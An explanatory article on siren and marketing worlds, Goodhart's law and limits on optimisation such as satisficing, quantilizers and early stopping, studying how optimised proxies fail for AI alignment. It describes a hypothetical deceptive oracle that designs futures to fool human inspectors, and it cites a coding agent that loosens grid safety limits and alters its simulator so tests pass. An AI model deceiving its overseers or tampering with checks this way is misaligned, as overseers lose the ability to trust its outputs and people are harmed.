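# Siren worlds and marketing worlds: searching for futures that only look good

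## What are siren worlds and marketing worlds?

A siren world is a possible future designed to be very bad while passing human inspection. A marketing world is a possible future optimised to appear good, and any badness in it is a side effect of that optimisation. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, introduced both terms in April 2014 on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. In his post, *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, he imagines people searching all possible futures and choosing the one they rate highest. He calls this an unconstrained search and argues that it is dangerous because it finds whichever future is best at winning approval.

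Nobody can carry out such a search by hand, but the idea matters because some proposals for giving an AI its goals, or for keeping it under control, come close to asking a machine to do it. One such proposal, by Paul Christiano, prompted Armstrong's post. Christiano researches AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.

### Christiano's proposal

Nobody knows how to write down human values in full. Indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, avoids this difficulty by defining the AI's goal in terms of what people would conclude after idealised reflection. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes it more broadly, as pointing to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano writes the idea as a utility function U(w), which is how good a person would judge a world w to be after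 an idealised process of reflection. The AI should take whichever action maximises the expected value of U(w). Its instructions therefore describe a judge without saying what is good.

Christiano (2012) tried to make the vague idea of "idealised reflection" exact in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. The designers first collect high-resolution data about a real human. They then define a virtual human mathematically as the simplest system that would match those data, according to the summary in *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The definition puts the virtual human in an environment with an unlimited computer, where the virtual human can make copies, assemble a community of helpers and think for as long as necessary. The process finally outputs a number, and the AI acts to make that number high.

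The AI doesn't have to run the process, only to reason about what the output would be, as Christiano and others explained in the 2012 LessWrong discussion *formalizing value extrapolation*. If people can see that a virtual human would give a low number to a world full of torture, an AI at least as clever as people should see it too. One commenter doubted this and imagined replacing the brain data with a cryptographic hash, a short scrambled fingerprint from which a brute-force search could in principle recover the original. The definition would still fix the same number, but an AI that couldn't break the hash could no longer work out from the definition that torture is bad. Another commenter worried that the AI might make the virtual human settle on a goal that was easy to maximise. The reply was that the virtual human should take no input from the AI.

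Christiano did not consider the scheme an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but described it as the first precise goal, to Christiano's knowledge, that would not *obviously* lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. Armstrong's thought experiment concerns terrible consequences that a judge fails to notice.

### The malicious oracle

Armstrong begins with a superintelligent AI that is evil and has hidden this from its makers. They have confined it as an oracle, an AI that may only answer questions or present proposals. They ask it to design future worlds, each with a plan for bringing it about. If people inspect a design and approve it, the plan goes into effect. Armstrong assumes that the plan works perfectly, so people get exactly the world they inspected. The constraints also force the AI to carry out each step honestly, so it can choose only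 which worlds to show.

An evil AI in this position would design a siren world. If human minds can be hacked in some crude way, such as by a series of coloured flashes, the AI will fill the world with flashes. But Armstrong thinks subtler methods would be enough, and describes one that would probably work on readers of LessWrong. At first the world looks complicated, wrong and even frightening, with a hint of something more behind it. The inspector follows the hint and starts to see patterns. These confirm the inspector's half-formed ideas about a worthwhile life, then suggest new ones, which further inspection also confirms. Each doubt leads to more evidence of how well the AI understands the inspector's values. The suffering is hidden at a level of complexity that no human mind will reach. Readers who are sure they would see through this can imagine the AI fooling someone else.

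The seduction story is only an illustration. The argument depends on a whole future universe being far more complex than everything people would use to judge it. Armstrong calls these tools of judgment the inspection criteria. They include people's values and preferences, the ways they would look into a future, the measures and summaries they would rely on, how they would follow up a first impression, and any cunning plans they might devise for finding out what is really going on.

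A rough count with invented numbers (Armstrong gives none) shows how much that leaves open. Suppose the inspectors ask a thousand yes-or-no questions, choosing each one based on the answers so far. They could end up with at most 2^1,000 different records of answers. Suppose also that a future has a million independent yes-or-no details, which is far fewer than a real one would have. There are then 2^1,000,000 possible futures, so an average record fits at least 2^999,000 of them. Even a perfect record would leave nearly everything else about the world undecided.

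Good answers to some questions may rule out many harms, so counting alone does not prove that any of the futures with a perfect record is horrible. Armstrong also assumes that the AI is a superintelligence with a very large space to work in. Its task is to produce a future that passes the inspection criteria while containing as much harm as possible. Armstrong thinks it would probably succeed unless the criteria were so perfect that they already included a good solution to the problem of value. People with such criteria would have solved the problem of building a friendly AI before they consulted the oracle.

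### The same futures without a designer

Armstrong then removes the evil AI from the argument. It was an intuition pump, a story to make it easier to accept that some dreadful futures would pass inspection. Any future the AI could have designed is possible whether or not anyone designs it. So a search through *all* possible futures will eventually find such futures, and people who inspected them would be fooled just as they would have been if the AI had presented them.

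This shows that the danger exists, but not that it is large. The same search will also find eutopias, futures that really are good, and many of those will look very attractive. Armstrong concedes that eutopias may be far more common than siren worlds, because a siren world needs a vast apparatus to conceal its horrors, and being happy seems easier than faking happiness while miserable. Someone who took the best-scoring world, or chose at random among the top contenders, might well be more likely to get a eutopia than a siren world. If siren worlds were the only danger, the case against searching would be fairly weak.

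The rest of the discussion is mostly about marketing worlds. The search ranks futures by how well they do under inspection, so any feature that improves the impression raises a future's rank, whether it helps the inhabitants, does nothing for them or hurts them. The futures near the top will therefore be ones in which everything serves to impress the inspector. A marketing world has no hidden evil purpose, unlike a siren world, whose attractive surface exists to cover intended harm. A eutopia will tend to score lower than it could, because it is good rather than arranged to seem good. Its people don't constantly display their happiness for a possible observer. Armstrong remarks that if every action a person took proclaimed happiness, that person would probably not really be happy.

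A commenter found it plausible that the future that looked best really would be good. Armstrong replied with a contest between two superintelligences. One has a population of independently happy people whom it does not aggressively compel. The other has human-like puppets that it can make do anything and appear to feel anything, so convincingly that an outside human observer cannot tell they are puppets. The observer wants to check that both worlds rank high on a scale that both superintelligences know. Armstrong asked which of them would score higher.

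On any scale that measures only what the observer can see, the puppeteer's best score is at least as high as its rival's. This is because the puppets can do anything the happy people would do of their own accord, as well as things that free and happy people never would. The puppeteer's best score is strictly higher unless the free people happen to behave in the top-scoring way.

The commenter then asked where persuasion ends and coercion begins, since reasons can also lead free people to act in very specific ways. Armstrong replied that the contest does not depend on drawing that line. An AI willing to "convince" its people to behave in any way the score requires would still have an advantage over an AI that will not sacrifice their happiness or the meaning in their lives to get that behavior. This is a reason to expect that the winning world will not be a eutopia, but it does not show how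 bad that world would be.

### Goodhart's law and the trouble with filters

Marketing worlds are an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. People want a good future, but they can't read goodness off a description, so they use a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what they want. Here the proxy is the inspection criteria, and the search turns them into a target. Armstrong refers to an old example from discussions of AI, in which wiring people's mouths into a smile is a more reliable way to demonstrate maximal happiness than making them happy. Smiles are good evidence of happiness as long as nobody is producing them for an observer's benefit.

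The inspection criteria by definition cover every method that people use to rank futures, so inspecting more carefully only adds to what the search selects for. Suppose people start with a summary function that reduces each future to a few figures and discards the poor ones. They then run a deeper automated check on the survivors and look over the winner themselves to check that nothing silly has happened. The search now selects for worlds that pass the summary, pass the automated check and also look good to the inspector.

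Suppose the summary counts smiles, and a world where mouths are wired into smiles ranks first. The designers then add a scan for the brain activity that usually goes with pleasure. This rules out the wired mouths, but the search still picks the highest-scoring future, which is now whichever one produces the most smiles and the most convincing scans, by whatever means. Armstrong writes that different criteria give different rankings, but that the top of each will hold marketing worlds and possibly siren worlds. Instead of adding criteria, the post suggests searching less or satisficing, which means accepting an option that is good enough rather than seeking the best.

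One commenter thought that machine learning already had a plainer word for this, "overfitting". Armstrong agreed that the ideas were close but did not accept the term. An overfitted model has captured random noise in its data instead of the underlying relationship. The search in the thought experiment may capture a real relationship between features of a future and people's approval of it, but that is the wrong relationship.

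### Was anyone proposing such a search?

In a comment under the post, Christiano disputed the link to the 2012 proposal. That proposal used brute-force searches only to find formal descriptions of physics and of human brains, as a kind of idealised induction, and not to look for good worlds. Christiano also asked why anyone would make the search more powerful than the process that evaluates its results. Armstrong replied that the proposal was only part of the motivation for the post and that the problem applied to optimisation and search in general.

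Christiano is right about what the 2012 proposal says. Its brute-force step fits a model to brain data, and no step presents futures for someone to inspect. The proposal still loosely resembles the search Armstrong worries about, because an AI that chooses its actions by the number a judge would output is steering towards futures that do well with that judge. His worry therefore applies to the extent that the judge can be fooled.

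Another commenter could not see how the search was supposed to happen. Nobody has the computing power to simulate whole universes, or even an Earth-sized piece of one, and the commenter argued that a siren world can't seduce people if it can't be shown to them. Armstrong pointed to Christiano's write-up, and then to a more ordinary situation in which people ask a future AI to simulate the consequences of its choice, glance at the result and approve or reject it. This involves hardly any search, but as in the oracle story, people judge a future by what the machine shows them.

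The commenter then argued that people should not have the oracle explore futures for them unless they can trust it, and that if they can, they could simply ask it to study human culture and explain what it has learned about the good. Armstrong took this as another argument against relying on an AI that is constrained but not friendly.

Someone else in the same thread agreed that there are far too many possibilities for any search to work through them all, but thought people were likely to build an AI that presents whatever it expects them to rate highest. Those instructions amount to an order to design a deceptive future, so the AI would not need to stumble on one. It would put far too much effort into making the world look good, and might leave dark things in it simply because the good appearance depended on them. The commenter called the result a siren world, but the reply was that it would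 be a marketing world.

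## Why would the world that looks best be a bad one?

The argument against an unconstrained search depends on the claim that the highest-scoring world will tend to be bad. A weaker claim, that it won't be the best world available, is much easier to accept. One commenter on *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* accepted the weaker claim but denied that the stronger one follows from it.

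### Two functions with different peaks

Let A be how good a world really is, and let B be the score people give it, which approximates A imperfectly. Suppose people accept any world whose B is above some threshold. While the threshold is low, raising it improves the average A of the accepted worlds. But a very high threshold may exclude the world with the highest A and leave only worlds that are highly optimised for B.

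The commenter granted all of this, but saw no reason in it why the world with the highest B should have a low A. Accepting worlds with lower scores lets in some that are better than the top scorer and some that are worse. If B is the best available estimate of A, the top scorer is still the best bet, even if it is predictably a marketing world. The commenter later gave a minimal model in which A and B are unrelated among the acceptable worlds. Choosing the highest B then yields the same A, on average, as choosing at random. To show that maximising B does harm, Armstrong needs a reason why a higher B should go with a *lower* A near the top of the scale.

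Armstrong agreed that different peaks were not enough, and replied that effort put into B is taken from A. If A is apples and B is bananas, the world with the most bananas probably has no apples. Another commenter suggested a second mechanism. A world gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, but exploiting a bias in the inspector stays about as hard, so past some point a trick is the easiest way to raise the score. This commenter still thought the top-scoring world might be very good, though much less good than the best one.

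Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a version of the fruit argument in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, and increasing any of them uses some of a limited resource. A robot maximises a proxy that counts only some of these attributes. If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could slightly lower a missing attribute, spend the freed resource on one the proxy counts, and score higher.

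The harm depends on how low the missing attributes can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommender whose designer cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best allocation is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A proxy that counts only revenue and engagement pushes those two up to about 7.1 each. If the other two fall to zero, the total is about 14, which is worse but not disastrous. For the general case, they prove that utility can fall below any given level if the missing attributes have a low enough floor and more of one attribute cannot indefinitely make up for the lack of another.

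### Do good things come together?

A different commenter doubted the trade-off, arguing that someone who asked only for a low abortion rate would probably also get less poverty and fewer unwanted pregnancies, because these things go together. Armstrong answered that an AI given that target would produce a world with no conception, or no humans. The commenter thought people could easily rule out such cases. An AI told to optimise a car for speed, efficiency and durability, with no mention of aerodynamics, still wouldn't build one shaped like a brick, because that shape would slow it down. A society optimised for freedom, education and a fair distribution of wealth should likewise do well on crime, and making it excellent in every respect except crime would take extra work. A malevolent designer might do that work, so the commenter accepted siren worlds but found marketing worlds implausible.

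The objection also applies to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, which assumes that every gain requires a loss elsewhere. In the real world, one change often improves several things at once. But a powerful optimiser will make all the changes of this kind that it can find, and after that only trade-offs remain. Armstrong made much the same point when he distinguished "there are worlds with high A and also high B" from the claim that the world with the highest A will also have a high B.

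Armstrong's main answer was that a marketing world is optimised to win the inspector's approval, not for wealth or education. A world under total control can always be made to look better than one that isn't, so he expected discreet but total control to be normal in marketing worlds. The commenter objected that total control is incompatible with liberty, which people would obviously ask for. Armstrong challenged the commenter to define liberty in code. When the commenter said that a strong AI would surely understand the word, Armstrong answered that understanding is pointless unless the AI is also motivated to act on it.

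The car analogy works because the AI has to make the car actually go fast, and air resistance slows a brick even if nobody mentions it. If the AI were scored on the speedometer reading, it could fit a false speedometer to a brick. Connections among good things therefore protect people much less when their criteria measure signs that an AI can produce without the things themselves than when they measure those things directly, and an inspector looking at a description of a future sees mostly signs.

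### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Goodhart's law covers several different failures. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the mildest kind. A score equals the goal plus some noise, so choosing the highest score selects partly for the goal and partly for lucky noise. The winner will fall short of its score, but if the noise is normally distributed, it will still be better than average. Any inexact measure has this problem. The A-and-B commenter also had this situation in mind, where the top scorer is overrated but still the best bet.

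*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes into a region where the usual relationship between score and goal no longer holds. For example, wind gauges may read too low in a hurricane because the wind exceeds what they were built for, so their readings no longer track damage as they do on ordinary days. A learned rule can also fail at the extremes because it left out terms that were too small to matter in the original data.

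*Causal* Goodhart requires someone to intervene, not just select. Good grades usually go with learning, but a teacher who alters the grades can raise them without students learning anything more.

In *adversarial* Goodhart, another agent with its own goals knows or anticipates the measure and exploits it. The standard example, which may be a legend, is that the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

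A siren world designed by an evil oracle is a case of adversarial Goodhart. The commenter who proposed this classification suggested that worlds found without a designer were regressional or extremal. Extremal fits them better, because the ordinary noise behind regressional Goodhart explains why a winner is overrated but not why it is horrible. A marketing world is a rare arrangement in which smiles no longer indicate happiness, and a search reaches it by pushing the score far beyond anything found in familiar societies. The same is true of a siren world that a search finds by chance. Causal Goodhart applies when an AI builds a world to order instead of picking one from a list, because making puppets smile raises the score without adding happiness, much as altering the grades raises them without adding knowledge.

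### A worked example

A small model shows how much difference these variants make. Each world has a true value V (the commenter's A) and an error X, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is V + X. Since V and X vary equally, V is on average half of any given score.

The best of 10,000 worlds scores about 5.4 and has an expected V of about 2.7. The best of 10 million scores about 7.5 and has an expected V of about 3.7. Searching a thousand times more worlds still raises expected V, but only by about one. Thomas (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, describes such a proxy as "inefficient, but it's not doomed".

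Suppose that one world in a million contains a trick that adds 20 to its score. Ten million worlds will include about ten of these, and each will easily outscore the best world without the trick. The search therefore chooses the highest-scoring of these, whose expected V is about 1.1. That is worse than the result of the much smaller search but better than a random world, whose expected V is 0, so the A-and-B commenter is right so far.

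If the trick also lowers V by 5 units but still adds a net 20 to the score, the winner's expected V falls to about −3.9. Only about one honest world in 20,000 is that bad. The table shows the winner's expected V in each case.

| Worlds searched | No trick | Trick adds 20 to the score | Trick also costs 5 units of V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 10 million | 3.7 | 1.1 | −3.9 |
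| 10 trillion | 5.2 | 3.7 | −1.3 |

The search of 10,000 worlds does well because it has only about a 1 percent chance of including a world with the trick. Results improve again in the last row because about 10 million of the 10 trillion worlds have the trick. They all get the same bonus, so which of them scores highest again depends partly on real quality. This recovery depends on there being only one trick, with a fixed bonus. If rarer tricks give ever larger bonuses, each larger search finds a new one.

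### Light and heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Roughly speaking, each tenfold increase in rarity then adds more to the value than the one before, whereas in a light-tailed distribution such as the normal, it adds less.

Thomas uses this distinction to work out when a proxy fails. Suppose people accept only worlds whose score V + X is above a threshold, and they keep raising the threshold. If V and X are normally distributed, a very high score most likely comes from both being fairly large, but if they have heavy tails, it most likely comes from one being enormous and the other ordinary. When the error X has the heavier tail, the enormous one is almost always X.

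*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives exact conditions, assuming that V and X are independent and that V has a finite mean.

- If X is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense called subexponential) and V's tail is sufficiently lighter, the expected V of the accepted worlds approaches the plain average of V as the threshold rises. All that selection gains nothing.
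- If X has a tail lighter than any exponential, in the sense that P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows, and V has no upper limit, the expected V of the accepted worlds grows without bound.

"Catastrophic" in the title of both works means no better than not optimising. A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* complained that this was a strange use of the word, since it describes a return to the starting point. According to the reply, the term echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses one skill while training on another, and the result cannot be worse than average under independence. In the same reply, the "average" for a superintelligent system might mean putting the world into a random state, which would be a global catastrophe. This matters for Armstrong's search too, because a random *possible* world may be nothing like the present one.

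Another reader thought independence implausible for the cases people worry about, because a proposal full of superhumanly clever manipulation breaks the usual link between an expert's opinion and real quality. There is no reason to expect the resulting error to behave like random noise.

Light-tailed error does not help on its own if the error depends on V. Kwa and colleagues describe a score that is perfectly accurate for worlds with V above 1 or below −1, and has normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 for the mediocre worlds in between. The score is unbiased and its error is light-tailed, but when the threshold is very high, nearly all the worlds that pass are mediocre ones with a huge error, since only mediocre worlds have any error. The paper gives the limit of expected V as 0. It should be 1, because worlds near the top of the mediocre band need the smallest error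 to pass, but either way expected V stops growing. If every world's score had this same normal error, expected V would keep growing without limit, so making the score more accurate for the best worlds makes the search worse.

Dependence can also do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimising a measure is useless, from a strong one, where it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, construct an example of the strong law. Their goal averages 1 and cannot fall below 0, and the error tends to be larger when the goal is smaller. As the threshold rises, the expected goal falls towards 0. With one choice of parameters, it is about 1/10,000 at a threshold of 100. A marketing world would have this structure if the arrangements that most impress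 an inspector also left the least room for happiness, as Armstrong suspects.

### Can a nearly perfect score still pick the worst world?

Even a very accurate score may not be safe to optimise, as Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. In their model, researchers train an agent until its values pass some test of similarity to human values, and then the agent optimises the world with ever greater power. They call a proxy catastrophic if, in the limit, optimising it drives expected human value to the lowest level of any possible state, whatever the starting distribution and method of optimisation.

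They begin with a finite number of states, each worth between 0 and 1, and a test that limits the fraction of states on which the agent and the humans can disagree. If humans consider no state perfect and do not value all states equally, a catastrophic proxy can pass whenever the test allows even one disagreement. Their example is a railway junction with two switches, which has four states. Humans value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, a crash, at 0. An agent that agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1 will cause it. Perfect states offer some protection, because a catastrophic proxy must undervalue every perfect state and overvalue a terrible one. If human values take at least three different levels and k states are perfect, the proxy has to be wrong about at least k + 1 states.

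With a continuous range of states, no level of accuracy guarantees that a proxy is safe. The test here limits how often the proxy may differ from the human value function by more than a set tolerance, on states sampled from a smooth distribution. A catastrophic proxy can pass however strict the limits are. Cross and colleagues build one by taking the human value function and adding a very thin spike at the worst state, which raises that state's score to the maximum. Sampling almost never lands on the spike, but a strong optimiser finds it. The state under the spike is in effect a siren world, and Armstrong's account of seductive worlds is an argument that human judgment has spikes of this kind.

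Their last model returns to apples and bananas but includes both in the proxy. The agent cares about everything humans care about but makes different trade-offs, so it ends up in a state where nothing can improve without something else getting worse. If the set of possible states is bounded, a proxy of this sort can keep human value at or below a given level exactly when at least one such state is that bad. A restaurant agent that cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction might sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. Reaching the worst possible state requires an oddly shaped set of possibilities, which they call "not terribly natural".

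These results all establish that catastrophic proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues say the results do not show how likely training is to produce one. They also say that the spike is not a particularly natural function, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. The same uncertainty applies to a search through possible worlds. People's inspection criteria are one particular proxy, and a theorem that some proxy could have a spike over a terrible world does not show that theirs does.

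Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to show that bad results are the normal case. They compare an agent that acts without any information, and so achieves little, with a very capable agent that maximises an arbitrary goal. The uninformed agent is harmless because doing serious damage takes competence. They count a result as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the two agents' results. Their example is a coding agent that runs a power grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. This improves its record but increases the risk of a huge blackout.

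Their theorem puts a minimum on how much information about human preferences a proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe. The minimum grows with the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes needed. Fallbacks are needed because any particular outcome will probably turn out to be unattainable. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest terabytes for a single outcome and millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem makes the strong assumption that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, whereas people who know that torture is bad in one world know that it is bad in others. A second theorem allows clusters of outcomes with equal value, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the number of fallbacks would stay enormous. But if even one cluster is so broad that a capable agent can nearly always reach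 it, the number of safe outcomes needed falls to about 1, and the proxy needs little more than the information needed to pick out one safe outcome.

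## Does it help to search less or settle for good enough?

If the danger comes from taking the highest-scoring world, people could deliberately take a lower-scoring one. Armstrong suggests several ways to do this in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, and they all rely on marketing worlds being rare. Few possible worlds meet the very specific requirements for a marketing world, so a method that doesn't always go for the top score might miss them all.

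### Armstrong's remedies

The simplest remedy is satisficing, which means choosing at random among all acceptable worlds, those that people would judge "pretty cool" or "really great". Armstrong expects the result to have positive value, because ordinary acceptable worlds far outnumber marketing worlds and siren worlds.

People could also draw a limited number of worlds at random and take the best. A sample of a thousand would almost certainly contain no marketing world, but it probably wouldn't contain anything good either. Armstrong guesses that finding good worlds would take at least a trillion draws. A larger sample offers better worlds but is more likely to include a marketing world. The commenter Lumifer suggested checking worlds one at a time and stopping at the first acceptable one. Armstrong added this rule to the post and called it better than taking the best of a sample.

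The last remedy restricts which worlds people consider. Suppose they face 25 yes-or-no decisions, such as which stocks to buy, which charities to support or which of 25 very different AIs to switch on. These decisions lead to 2^25 possible futures, or about 33.5 million. Armstrong thinks a set this small is unlikely to contain a marketing world, provided none of the AIs is trying to score well under inspection. The set is also much more likely than 33.5 million random worlds to contain an acceptable one, because its worlds result from decisions people consider important.

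### How large should the search be?

Suppose one possible world in a million is acceptable and as good as it looks, and one in a billion is a marketing world, which scores higher than any acceptable one. The table shows how often each rule leads to each result with these invented numbers.

| Rule | Finds nothing acceptable | Picks a good world | Picks a marketing world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
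| Best of 1 million | 37% | 63% | 0.1% |
| Best of 10 million | 0.005% | 99% | 1% |
| Best of 1 billion | almost never | 37% | 63% |
| Best of 10 billion | almost never | 0.005% | 99.995% |
| First world to pass | never | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The first world to pass is a marketing world only about 0.1 percent of the time, because there are a thousand acceptable worlds for every marketing world. A random choice among all the worlds that pass has the same odds, but people would have to find all of them first. If finding nothing also counts as a failure, even the best fixed sample, about 7 million worlds, fails about 0.8 percent of the time.

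One commenter couldn't see how a narrower search would help, since a random sample contains, on average, the same proportion of bad worlds as the whole. This is true, which is why Lumifer's rule gives exactly the underlying odds. Armstrong replied that the problem comes from picking the top-scoring world in the sample, because a single marketing world scores higher than any number of acceptable ones. If one world in 10^100 were acceptable and one in 10^120 were a siren or marketing world, people could draw 10^101 or 10^102 worlds and almost certainly find an acceptable one without drawing a siren or marketing world.

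Raising the standard for passing also makes a horrific result more likely in this example, which a commenter found counter-intuitive. If the standard is so high that only one ordinary world in a billion passes, the marketing worlds still pass and make up half of the worlds that do. At one ordinary world in ten billion, they make up 91 percent.

Another commenter compared the search to a machine that pays money each time someone presses a button, but with a one-in-five-million chance of killing them. Each press of the search button reveals a new world, which may be better than the best so far or may be a siren world that nobody can resist. The commenter proposed stopping when the likely improvement from one more press no longer justifies the risk, and offered this as an alternative to restricting the search. Armstrong considered it a constrained search too.

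### When bad worlds are not rare

The button calculation assumes the machine produces worlds at random. The same commenter advised never pressing the button if an AI can choose which worlds to show, because the first world might already be a siren world. Someone else pointed out that satisficing doesn't protect against the evil oracle in Armstrong's story. Armstrong agreed, and thought satisficing would probably be worse than maximising in that case. One likely reason is that an oracle that only has to reach "good enough" can devote less of the world to appearances and more to harm. The remedy would also fail against an oracle that maximised the score without any evil intentions.

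Bad worlds might be common even in a random sample. One commenter imagined worlds run by an almost-friendly AI, whose makers got its values nearly but not exactly right. These could look like siren or marketing worlds. There are more ways to get an AI's values wrong than right, so such worlds could outnumber the good ones. If one world in 100,000 were of this kind and passed inspection, the first world to pass in the example would be bad 91 percent of the time. Armstrong replied only that this was an interesting thought.

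The relative numbers of good and bad worlds matter much more for satisficing, which takes the first acceptable world, than for a full search. When a commenter argued that siren worlds would be rarer than friendly ones, Armstrong answered that this was beside the point, since siren worlds are dangerous because they score highly, not because they are common. That is right for a search that takes the top-scoring world, but a satisficer is protected only by the rarity of bad worlds.

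Limiting the choice to 25 decisions runs into a different problem. Suppose one decision is whether to buy stock in a small AI start-up, and the investment lets the company build a paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI is more likely to exist, and so to make paperclips, if people approve the future in which they fund the company. It therefore has a reason to make that future look good, which would take a tiny share of its resources. Armstrong had ruled out AIs that optimise for the inspection, but this one isn't on the list of options and appears years later as a consequence of the purchase.

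In another version of this objection, inspecting a predicted future is itself dangerous. The inspector looks at a random spot and sees a billboard with a persuasive argument for building a paperclip maximiser, along with instructions. If the inspector follows them, the original decision no longer matters, so the commenter thought the procedure could be lethal even for choosing which shoelace to tie first. To be safe, people would need to rule out such an AI in every future they look at, which is much harder than checking 25 known AIs.

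One commenter made a broader complaint, saying they were "kinda horrified" by remedies that amount to pursuing the wrong goal less effectively. The commenter argued that people who know their goal leaves out something important should not take over the world with it, even half-heartedly. This complaint is justified if the score is a bad guide at every level. Armstrong's remedies don't improve the score, and they assume that it is a good guide over most of its range and fails only near the top.

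### Quantilizers

A quantilizer is an agent that picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of a trusted set of options. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in 2015. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) discuss it in *Embedded Agency* as a way to optimise somewhat, but not too much.

A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, which is a rule for drawing options at random. People must be confident that the average harm from an option drawn this way, c, is small. The quantilizer ranks the options by score, keeps the top fraction q and draws one of those. Discarding the rest makes each remaining option 1/q times as likely as before. In the worst case, all the harm was in the part it kept, so the expected harm is at most c/q. If c is 0.001 and q is 1 percent, the expected harm is at most 0.1. Demski and Garrabrant give this bound for how much the score overestimates an option's value, but the same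 reasoning works for any harm that cannot be negative.

The bound holds even if nobody knows which options are harmful. Demski and Garrabrant compare the base distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely to be safe, even if no one can confirm that any particular apple is.

Armstrong's random choice among acceptable worlds works the same way. In the example, the base distribution is all possible worlds, and about one in a million passes, so q is one in a million. If a marketing world does one unit of harm and other worlds do none, c is one in a billion. The bound is 0.001, which matches the 0.1 percent chance of picking a marketing world. Choosing only from the best tenth of the passing worlds raises that chance to 1 percent, and choosing from the best thousandth makes picking a marketing world practically certain.

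The objections about malicious oracles and almost-friendly AIs are reasons to think that c is large. An oracle that fills the list with siren worlds makes the bound useless. Because c is an average, a rare world can also dominate it if it does enough harm. A world that turns up once in a billion draws but does a billion units of harm adds one unit to c.

Demski and Garrabrant don't know where a trusted distribution would come from or how anyone would estimate its average error. They also warn that lowering q is tempting because it seems to improve the results, but the risk grows until the method fails, possibly with no sign beforehand. And if a quantilizer improves itself or builds another agent, nothing in its design specifically favors making the new version a quantilizer too.

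One possible base distribution came up in the 2014 thread, where a commenter suspected that Armstrong's "random" acceptable world was actually a *plausible* one, weighted by how likely it was to come about. People work to bring about the worlds they want, so plausible futures reflect human values to some extent, unlike random possible worlds. The 25 decisions have the same advantage. But a distribution based on what people are likely to do is only as safe as those actions, which may include investing in the wrong start-up.

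### Stopping in time

In machine learning, the closest equivalent of searching less is early stopping, or ending training before the score reaches its maximum. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) worked out when to stop training an agent that learns by trial and error from a proxy reward.

They derive their rule from geometry, treating each way the agent could behave as a point that records how often the agent takes each action in each situation. Together the points form a solid with flat faces. A reward function corresponds to a direction, and the angle between the proxy and the true reward measures how much they disagree. Inside the solid, the agent can move straight along the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward as long as the angle is under 90 degrees. When the agent reaches a face, it can only slide along it, and the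 new direction may lower the true reward while still raising the proxy.

People who use the rule must first set an upper limit on the angle. Training then stops when further changes in behaviour add less proxy reward than a cut-off that depends on this limit. Karwowski and colleagues proved that no true reward within the limit can fall before this point. They tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids and branching trees, where they knew the true reward. Without early stopping, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. Early stopping prevented the fall every time, but it lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. The loss is large because the rule stops training as soon as *any* possible true reward would start to fall, even if most others would keep rising.

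The guarantee also disappears if the real angle is larger than the limit, and in the worst case the agent does as badly as it would without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of training data or from expert judgments of the true reward. That might work for a narrow task, but applying it to a whole future would require reliable judgments of which worlds are good.

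Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue for a principled limit on optimisation because nobody can tell in advance when more of it will start to do harm. Developers of general-purpose AI can't write down their true goal as a formula, so they can't measure how the proxy's errors behave at the extremes. Maier and colleagues consider harm a plausible default because a proxy for human preferences leaves so much out. Developers could limit optimisation by stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or by restricting a model's capacity so that it can't be optimised beyond a certain point.

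This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't tell developers where to set the limit. A safety margin has to be measured from the breaking point, and the argument's premise is that nobody knows where that is. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested a test that might give a rough idea. People would give an oracle only half of their requirements and see how often its worlds happened to meet the other half. By repeating this with increasingly strong searches, they could see when the worlds began to meet the hidden requirements less often. But people would already have thought of those hidden requirements, and the ones nobody has thought of might fail sooner.

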